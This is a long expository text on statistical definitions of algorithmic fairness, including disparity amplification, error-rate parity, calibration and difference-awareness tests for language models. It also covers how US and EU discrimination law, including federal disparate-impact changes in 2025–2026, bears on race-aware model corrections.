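In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three spaces that most definitions of fairness treat as one. The "construct space" contains the qualities that a decision ought to depend on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The "observed space" contains measurements of those qualities, such as the score on a perseverance questionnaire. The "decision space" contains the results, such as offers of a place. Each space has its own distances between people, so we can ask how much the measurements, and then the decisions, distort the real differences.

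In this framework, a rule is fair if people whose real qualities are similar get similar decisions. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so a designer has to assume something about them. One assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that the measured distances between people are close to the real ones. Another is "we're all equal", which means that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large gap between groups in the measurements is an error.

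Individual fairness works as intended if the measurements accurately reflect the differences between people. Suppose the measurements distort the distance between any two people by at most 0.01, and the decision rule distorts it by at most another 0.02. Two people who are truly 0.05 apart then get decisions that are at most 0.08 apart. But if an exam understates one group's ability, two equally able applicants can get very different scores, and a rule that treats similar scores similarly may admit one and refuse the other.

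If the groups are really alike, statistical parity is the natural test, however bad the measurements are. Friedler and colleagues prove that, in that case, giving every group nearly the same distribution of decisions keeps the whole process from distorting differences between groups much more than differences within them. If the groups are not alike, the same policy gives members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than less qualified people in other groups.

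The second assumption can also express a moral choice. Someone might accept that groups differ in ability at 18 but blame the difference on schools and neighbourhoods. They might then argue that a college should ignore it because applicants did not choose where they grew up. The mathematics is the same as if the groups were alike. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a set of applicants and still want different tests for discrimination.

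### When a gap is larger than the real difference

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use these assumptions to ask how large a gap in decisions can be before the real differences no longer explain it. A model has "disparity amplification" if

distance between the groups' decisions > distance between the groups' real qualities

where both sides use total variation distance. For a yes-or-no decision, this compares the gap in selection rates with the gap in the shares of people who are really qualified. For the imaginary bank with green and blue applicants, the gap in selection rates is 30 points (50% and 20%), but the gap in the shares who would repay is only 18 (50% and 32%). The bank therefore amplifies the disparity, even though its scores are calibrated.

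Yeom and Tschantz say an assumption supports a test if passing the test rules out amplification and a perfectly accurate model would pass. By this standard, the assumption that "we're all equal" supports statistical parity. If the groups really differ, parity still prevents amplification, but the accuracy of a model that satisfies parity, averaged over the two groups, can be no higher than 1 minus half the real gap. For the bank, that limit is 91%.

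Faithful measurement supports equalised odds. The reason is a short calculation. With true positive rates and false positive rates both equal across groups,

gap in selection rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

and the first factor is never larger than 1 in size. Equal true positive rates alone are not enough. If the bank approved 80% of would-be repayers in each group, but also 20% of green would-be defaulters and no blue ones, it would select 50% of green applicants and about 26% of blue ones. That gap of 24 points is still larger than 18.

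If the records are biased, equalised odds can allow amplification too. Suppose that equal shares of the two groups really deserve loans but the records show 50% and 32%. A model that exactly reproduces the records satisfies equalised odds, yet its approval rates differ by 18 points when the real gap is zero. Predictive parity, which requires people who receive the same decision to have the same average outcomes in each group, gives no protection whether or not the records are biased. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy it while selecting nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

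Yeom and Tschantz doubt that a recorded gap between groups is often either wholly real or wholly an error in the records, so they also allow a mixture, in which a share α of the gap is real. The gap in decisions may then be at most α times the recorded gap. In Broward County, the records show a 12-point gap in reoffending between black and white defendants, but there is evidence that police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. Someone who thought that half of the gap was real would accept a gap of up to 6 points in high-risk ratings. Yeom and Tschantz leave the choice of α to social research and public debate.

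It is usually impossible to check for amplification directly, because that would require measuring the real qualities. A model without amplification may still be unfair in other ways. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If half of each group is qualified, the model selects the same share of each.

The definition would also permit a lottery that gave loans to a random 50% of green applicants and a random 32% of blue ones, because that 18-point gap matches the real gap in repayment. A stricter version multiplies the real gap by how strongly the decision depends on whether applicants would repay, and allows a gap no larger than the result. If the groups are equally large, the lottery would give loans to 43% of applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would default, so the stricter version would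 allow a gap of less than one point and rule the lottery out.

### The case for comparing groups

Comparing groups requires only records, so an outsider can do it without a company's help, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. A company also cannot change the result by rewriting its code without changing its decisions, as it sometimes can with a test for proxy use.

Group comparisons can also reveal harm that nobody intended. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recounts the case of the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began requiring a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement drastically reduced the number of eligible black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled against the company, regardless of its motive.

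A gap between groups can justify an investigation without proving discrimination. Yeom and Tschantz treat a failed test this way, since the cause could be a bad algorithm, biased records or a lack of informative features. They do not offer a method for removing the gap, because they think removing it would leave its cause in place and could introduce another kind of discrimination.

### Equal standards can produce unequal error rates

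The main statistical objection is that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on how the decision-maker treats people. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to anyone with a chance of at least 50%, regardless of colour.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 people with a 90% chance | 50 people with a 60% chance |
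| Refused | 50 people with a 30% chance | 50 people with a 30% chance |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 90% | 60% |
| Share of would-be repayers who get a loan | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Share of would-be defaulters who get a loan | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 20 of 55 (36%) |

The lender applies the same standard to everybody, yet the groups differ in each of the last three rows. Green borrowers repay more often, so it might look as if the lender demands more of them. To equalise the last row without changing its green loans, the lender would have to refuse about 33 of the 50 blue applicants who have a 60% chance of repaying.

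A double standard affects people near the threshold, but error rates also include people far from it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make comparisons of success rates misleading in practice.

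Corbett-Davies and Goel show what equalising error rates would involve in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose a court detains everyone whose estimated risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. It would then detain a larger share of the black defendants who would not reoffend than of the white defendants who would not. The best way to equalise these shares would be to raise the threshold for black defendants to 31% and lower it for white defendants to 17%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) The court would then detain some white defendants who posed less risk than black defendants it released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that black communities could lose too, because much violent crime happens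 between people who know each other.

Hardt and colleagues hope that equalising error rates will encourage decision-makers to collect better data about the group they predict badly. In Broward County, however, the predictions were slightly better for black defendants. When one defendant who reoffended was randomly paired with one of the same race who did not, the reoffender had the higher risk estimate in 76% of black pairs and 75% of white pairs. When Corbett-Davies and Goel discarded information about black defendants, the share of black defendants wrongly detained fell, but it matched the share for white defendants only when the 76% had dropped to 57%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

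A group's error rate can improve because of a policy that hurts the group. If a court detains 30 of 100 black defendants who would not reoffend, the error rate is 30%. If police then arrest another 50 low-risk black people for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 20%.

These arguments show that unequal error rates are weak evidence of a double standard, but they depend on accurate risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrests are a biased measure of crime and suggest predicting violent offences, where they expect less bias. Someone who believes the groups are really alike would regard the difference between 21% and 12% as an error.

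Calibration is not sufficient either. A bank could score applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. In a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to rules that limit the influence of protected attributes. They show that both kinds of rule typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another available policy would be better for everyone concerned.

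### Two comparisons that agree

Comparing how often groups get loans is an unreliable test for discrimination, and so is comparing how often they repay them, but the two comparisons can be much more reliable together. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes looking for a group that gets loans less often and also repays them more often. If both are true, the lender is holding that group to a higher standard, provided that the group's share of applicants with a given chance of repayment either always rises or always falls as that chance increases.

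Under this condition, one group's chances of repaying are generally lower than the other's. With a common threshold, the weaker group gets loans no more often than the other, and its borrowers repay no more often. A group that gets loans less often and repays more often must therefore face a higher threshold. In the example above, the groups get loans equally often, so the combined test correctly shows no evidence of discrimination.

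The condition can fail when a lender can tell good risks from bad more easily in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a lender applies the same 50% threshold to both groups and lends to 50% of the first and 38% of the second, with repayment rates of 62% and 67%. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group. Gaebler and Goel checked data on online loans, law students' bar exams, defendants awaiting trial and police stops, and found that the condition held approximately in all four. They did not have all the information the decision-makers used, so these checks are approximate too.

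They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California. Police show signs of a double standard when they search one group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The results indicated widespread discrimination against black and Hispanic people. This is much stronger evidence than a difference in search rates alone.

### Four rules, five tests

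The next table compares verdicts on rules from earlier sections. A question mark means that the answer depends on a further assumption.

| Rule | Statistical parity | Individual fairness | Proxy use | Delayed outcome | Later hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable fair rule for three applicants | Fails (35% of green, 15% of blue) | Passes | ? | ? | ? |
| Masked postcode rule | Passes | ? Fails if the metric ignores postcode | Present (association of 1 with race) | ? | ? |
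| Lending under parity when group A is small | Passes | ? Fails if the metric is the chance of repaying | Present (uses the group directly) | Fails (A's average falls by 5.25 points) | ? |
| High common admissions cutoff without grades | Fails | ? | ? | ? | Passes if the hiring cost is 1.2 |
| **What the test requires** | Each person's group and decision | A similarity metric | White-box access and each person's group | A model of how decisions change people | A model of the next decision-maker |

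Statistical parity is the only test that gives a definite answer in every row, because it requires only the records. In each row, its result also differs from that of at least one other test. The examples were likely to produce disagreement, so they are weak evidence of how often the tests conflict in practice.

Some of the question marks come from missing facts. For example, we cannot say how the masked bank's loans affect its borrowers without knowing how many will repay. Others depend on a judgement. The three applicants' positions on the line have an association of 0.25 with colour, so an auditor with a low enough threshold would flag them as a possible proxy. Someone would then have to decide whether the lender had a good reason to use them.

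Whether the admissions cutoff satisfies individual fairness depends on whether the metric compares students' exam scores or the true ability those scores measure. If it compares scores, the rule fails, because students just above and just below the cutoff get opposite decisions. The rule can pass if the metric compares true ability, because random error in the exam makes a student's chance of admission rise gradually with ability, by at most about 0.4 for each point.

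Under disparity amplification, the answer also depends on how much the groups are believed to differ. Admission rates differ by about 20 points, and the shares of students who are really worth hiring differ by about 30, so the college does not amplify the disparity. But an auditor who believed that the groups were equally able would count all 20 points as amplification.

### When identical treatment is the mistake

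Treating groups identically can also make risk estimates less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who read the scores the same way for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that tests of language models encourage this kind of mistake. Of the 37 sets of bias questions they reviewed, 32 were based on treating groups identically. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. In one, a shop bans headwear, and the model must choose whether the shop could legally stop a job applicant from wearing a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion.

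They score "difference awareness" as the share of correct answers to questions where the groups should be distinguished. A second score checks that the model does not distinguish between groups everywhere:

contextual awareness = C / (C + W)

where C is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, and W is the number on which it picks one out when it should treat both the same. Guessing gives about one-third on either score.

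In late 2024, two models that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on these. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made their difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

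The problem persists in some newer models. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. One set of questions asks which of two assumptions is more harmful, such as assuming that a man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion, or assuming the same of a man with a briefcase. When one assumption was worse, GPT-5.6 Luna identified it only 17% of the time. After follow-up prompts, most of which asked it to avoid bias, the average fell below 1%.

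Zhang and colleagues think that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They got better results when they asked a model whether group membership mattered before asking for its answer. On the questions about harmful assumptions, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 17% to 42%. Judging by their figures, the model still recognised about 96% of the cases where the two assumptions were equally harmful.

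The explanation is less convincing for questions about offensive phrases. On these, the same model scored 27% without the extra step, 44% when the researchers supplied the right answer to the first question, and 43% when they supplied the wrong one. Recognising the relevant difference therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

Encouraging models to notice differences between groups can also make them find differences that aren't there. On questions about affirmative action in different occupations, the two-step method raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness from 77% to 90%, but the overall results imply that its accuracy on questions where neither group needed help fell from 44% to 14%. In *DART* (2026), models trained to recognise differences sometimes justified their answers with stereotypes or overlooked a real harm.

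The scoring of the affirmative action questions also depends on an answer to the dispute about gaps. One question is whether there should be an effort to increase the number of college teachers who are black Americans or white Americans. The keyed answer is black Americans, because they are underrepresented in that job. A model that answers "neither" may have missed a relevant fact, or its answer may reflect the view that underrepresentation alone does not justify intervention. Wang and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such values, and suggest that users choose the question sets that suit their purpose.

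## Whether the law allows a decision-maker to take group membership into account

Several remedies in the earlier sections work only if the decision-maker knows each person's group and acts on it. Examples are Dwork and colleagues' fair affirmative action, the separate lending thresholds that the bank in Liu and colleagues' model usually needs, and the separate admissions cutoffs that the college in Kannan and colleagues' model uses to make an employer group-blind. If the groups are races or sexes, all of them may count as disparate treatment, and good intentions alone are not a defence.

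A decision-maker that ignores group membership runs a different legal risk, which is that its rule may have a disparate impact. Some uses of group data avoid the conflict between the two risks. Datta and colleagues' repair algorithm and Lindholm and colleagues' insurance formula both require people's groups during the analysis, but the finished model gives the same answer to two people who differ only in group.

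### Pursuing parity through hair length

Some developers try to satisfy both the disparate treatment and disparate impact doctrines with a model that uses the protected attribute during training but not when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model moves toward parity by relying on whatever other features correlate with group membership.

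One paper simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. Past hiring decisions depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. A candidate with 12 years' experience had a 99% chance of being hired. Women also had longer hair, according to the text, but the printed formulas give longer hair to the more experienced group. A model that imitated these decisions was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the men's rate.

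Training for parity without showing the model anyone's sex raised that figure to 105%, but accuracy fell to 74%. The new model scored applicants higher for having long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience and selected some long-haired men with too little.

Few employers record hair length, but the same thing can happen with any feature that partly reveals sex. If the features reveal sex completely, a powerful enough model can reconstruct it and make the same decisions it would make with sex as an input. Lipton and colleagues think the two models should be equally suspect under the law. They also point out that this kind of training gives developers an incentive to add features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job.

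For any pair of hiring rates, the provably most accurate rule sets a separate threshold for each group, hiring the candidates most likely to be qualified until it reaches that group's rate. A group-blind rule with the same rates is less accurate unless it chooses the same people. The designer can also guarantee that no woman loses a job she would have got without the correction.

Their other main example used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated prejudice by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. A model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind method raised this ratio only to 77.6%, and 5 of the 43 people it newly rejected were women. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy,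 and to nearly 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point.

The theorem covers all blind methods, although the experiments tested only one. It assumes that the designer knows each candidate's true chance of being qualified, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate from unrepresentative data. The larger obstacle is that separate thresholds are the practice US employment law most explicitly forbids.

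### Employment tests, *Ricci* and college admissions

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act governs discrimination in employment. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the example of a city that finds a written exam predicts which white firefighters will make good captains, while a field test works better for everyone else. Weighting the two parts differently by race would violate Title VII, even though it would make the predictions more accurate. Dwork and colleagues' recruiter, who wants to judge minority candidates by science instead of economics, would have the same problem. Courts have been more flexible about sex in physical tests, and one upheld a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women.

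In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that New Haven had committed disparate treatment by discarding its promotion exams because the results differed by race. The city would have needed a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and the large gap in pass rates was not enough. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

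This suggests that a developer has more freedom while building a model than after seeing whom it selects. Lipton and colleagues note that blind training fits the Court's idea of designing a fair test in advance. The law may therefore treat the method that rewards long hair more favorably than the one that hires the strongest women.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds anyone who receives federal money. A college may still give an applicant credit for qualities such as courage in overcoming discrimination, but it may not use essays to recreate race-conscious admissions.

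Racial cutoffs like those in Kannan and colleagues' model are very hard to defend after this decision, even if they only correct a known bias in the exam. A college can still use their policy of a high common cutoff without grades, because it doesn't use race.

### What the federal government has changed since April 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect on each disparate-impact rule depends on that rule's legal source.

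| Area | Change | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Removes disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit | Final, in force since 21 July 2026, under challenge in court |
| Housing | Would repeal the housing department's disparate-impact rules | Proposed in January 2026 |
| Employment | Justice Department opinion that the existing guidelines are unconstitutional | Issued in June 2026, leaves Title VII unchanged |
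| Employment | Would rescind the guidelines on hiring tests, including the four-fifths rule | Sent for White House review by October 2026 |
| Employment | Would end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforce | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Federal funding | Removes disparate impact from several departments' Title VI rules | Final, December 2025 to July 2026 |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made the lending change in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The bureau reads the Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and three other organisations sued in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Lenders must follow the new rule until a court sets it aside.

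Lending law also contains an unusual exception, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself permits special purpose credit programmes (NFHA, 2026). These can serve groups that would otherwise have trouble getting loans, so they are the most natural legal basis for a threshold that takes group membership into account. The new rule changes the requirements for programmes run by for-profit lenders. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) reports that the bureau cited *SFFA* when it questioned programmes based on race or sex.

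Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposes to repeal its disparate-impact regulations. The repeal would leave the details to judges, but it would not overturn the Court's decision.

In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. An employer must show that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, a claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The June 2026 opinion interprets both provisions in employers' favour. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable,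 useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and every claimant must identify an equally effective alternative.

Courts don't have to accept this interpretation, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) stresses that private and state-law claims remain available. The department also still accepts unequal effects as evidence when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). On that view, Gaebler and Goel's combined test would be more useful to a claimant than a gap in selection rates, because it tests for a double standard.

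The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. Its regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 on rescinding the hiring-test guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review, the rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines, so the four-fifths rule would not immediately disappear from federal law. The EEOC (2026) also proposes to abolish the workforce reports that employers file. Claimants could still demand an employer's own records during a lawsuit, but regulators would have less information for deciding whom to investigate.

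The changes to federal funding rules may matter most, because private claimants have been unable to sue under the Title VI disparate-impact regulations since 2001, which left enforcement to the agencies. The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), as did the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department removed its provisions on 24 July without first inviting comments (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, 2026).

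### When a neutral criterion becomes an unlawful proxy

As the federal government retreated from disparate impact, it took a stricter view of some proxies. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance that treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if a recipient of federal money chose it as a substitute for race or sex. Its examples include recruiting in particular areas because of their racial make-up and asking applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome, if the purpose is to favour certain groups. The University of California, Los Angeles, whose decisions shifted towards applicants with characteristics typical of minorities, would be an obvious target if someone could prove that purpose.

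Such guidance is the department's interpretation, and at least one court has been more permissive. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school. The policy reserved places for students from each middle school and did not consider race, but critics argued that officials had designed it to reduce the number of Asian American students. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

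State laws focus more on proxies that harm protected groups, and they do not always require intent. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected classes. The law doesn't define a proxy, so if an employer prefers applicants who live nearby because they are more punctual, and most nearby applicants are white, a court will have to decide whether the correlation is enough to make location a proxy for race.

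California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. This is the broad, statistical sense of the word, but a correlation alone does not make an employer liable. The regulations also make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to a claim or a defence, so testing can help an employer later.

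Colorado's 2021 insurance law comes closest to Lindholm and colleagues' distinction between a legitimate predictor and a proxy for the customer's group membership. It covers outside consumer data and algorithms that correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, such as expected losses. The state applied detailed rules to life insurers first and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

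Colorado's broader AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Act did not count testing a system for bias or widening an applicant pool to increase diversity as discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 while they argued over changes.

Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to NFHA. A company operating nationally may therefore have to satisfy both a state that penalises unequal effects and a federal government that is suspicious of attempts to reduce them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking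 for unintentional bias.

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, and in most cases no business reason can justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Using a proxy can be either kind of discrimination. In a 2015 case, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and much lower elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and might otherwise be indirect discrimination. EU law also permits some positive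 action, but the Court has rejected automatic preferences for women in hiring and promotion.

### What a claimant could do with each notion

Individual fairness resembles a common way of proving disparate treatment, where a rejected applicant points to a similar applicant from another group who succeeded. The claimant needs both applicants' files and an argument that their differences don't matter to the decision. A judge or jury then decides who is "similarly situated", which amounts to choosing part of a similarity metric. But the law protects fewer people than the Lipschitz condition does. An applicant refused at a score of 619 has no discrimination claim against a lender that approves everyone at 620, unless race or another protected characteristic was the reason.

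A claimant who finds that a lender used postcodes as a proxy for race could claim disparate treatment if the lender chose them to exclude black applicants. Emails or design documents may be better evidence of that intent than the model. If nobody intended to exclude black applicants, the claimant needs a disparate-impact claim, where the law still allows one, and must normally identify the specific practice that caused the disparity between groups.

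Datta and colleagues' method suits that requirement, since it identifies a step in the model and measures its influence. A repaired model that is nearly as accurate could also serve as the less discriminatory alternative. The claimant would need data on people's groups and a court order for access to the model. Title VII also allows a claimant to challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, as in a neural network with no separable steps.

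Claims based on delayed harm are harder to bring. Courts have allowed claims that lenders targeted minority neighbourhoods with harmful loans, which are the closest legal counterpart to Liu and colleagues' active harm. A borrower would need records of defaults by group and evidence of what would have happened without the loan. The claim also weakens as the harm gets further from the decision. When Miami sued two banks over the effects of foreclosures on the city, the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the city had to show a direct relation between the banks' conduct and the city's losses, as well as that the losses were foreseeable. A claim against a bank that lends too much in order to satisfy parity faces a further difficulty, because the people harmed are the ones the bank approved.

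In Kannan and colleagues' model, the clearest legal claim is against the employer. Demanding a higher grade from one racial group than from another is disparate treatment, even if the employer's statistics are correct. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar statistical defence from a Los Angeles employer that had required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. To prove disparate treatment in the model, a claimant would need the grades and job offers of graduates from both groups.

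The law has no general counterpart to pipeline equal opportunity. A graduate cannot ordinarily hold a college liable for an employer's inferences. Opposite biases at the two stages do not cancel in law as they can in the model, so a policy that is perfectly fair from start to finish can be unlawful at both. In 1982 the Court held that an employer whose exam excluded too many black candidates could not defend it by promoting a larger share of the black candidates who passed.

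### Is correcting a model a form of affirmative action?

Bent concludes that statutes and the Constitution leave some room for designers to take race into account. One argument is that a court might not treat a machine-learning model as an "employment related test", in which case the 1991 ban would not apply. Another relies on older Supreme Court decisions that allow voluntary affirmative action to correct a clear imbalance in a workforce. The EEOC withdrew its own affirmative action guidance in June 2026 (HR Dive, 2026), but those decisions remain law until the Court overrules them.

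The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that Bent's question, whether affirmative action can justify a correction, often comes too early. We should first ask whether the correction discriminates against anyone. A developer who notices that a model works badly for black applicants and collects better data has thought about race but has not held anyone to a different standard. Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that the law sometimes allows a model to use race to decide which other features to rely on. In hiring, that argument conflicts with the ban on weighting a test differently by race.

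Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang are more pessimistic in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They think courts are likely to treat many technical corrections as affirmative action and compare them with the University of Michigan's system of giving minority applicants 20 extra points, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2003. They suggest relying instead on government contracting cases, in which public bodies have defended preferences by documenting their own past discrimination. *SFFA* has since strengthened the legal objection to affirmative action, and in 2025 the Court held unanimously that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim.

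The answer depends largely on whether the legal test concerns the finished model or the reasons for building it. If each racial group has its own threshold, changing an applicant's recorded race can change the decision, so race is plainly a cause. If a model is trained for parity without race as an input, changing the record has no effect, although concern about race affected every weight in the model. An employer has an even stronger position if it chooses between two equally accurate, group-blind models because one produces a smaller gap. It treats every applicant the same way, no applicant had a right to the other model, and employers are expected under the statute itself to adopt such alternatives. Opponents can reply that the employer still chose the model because of race, an argument close to the Justice Department's objection to disparate-impact liability.
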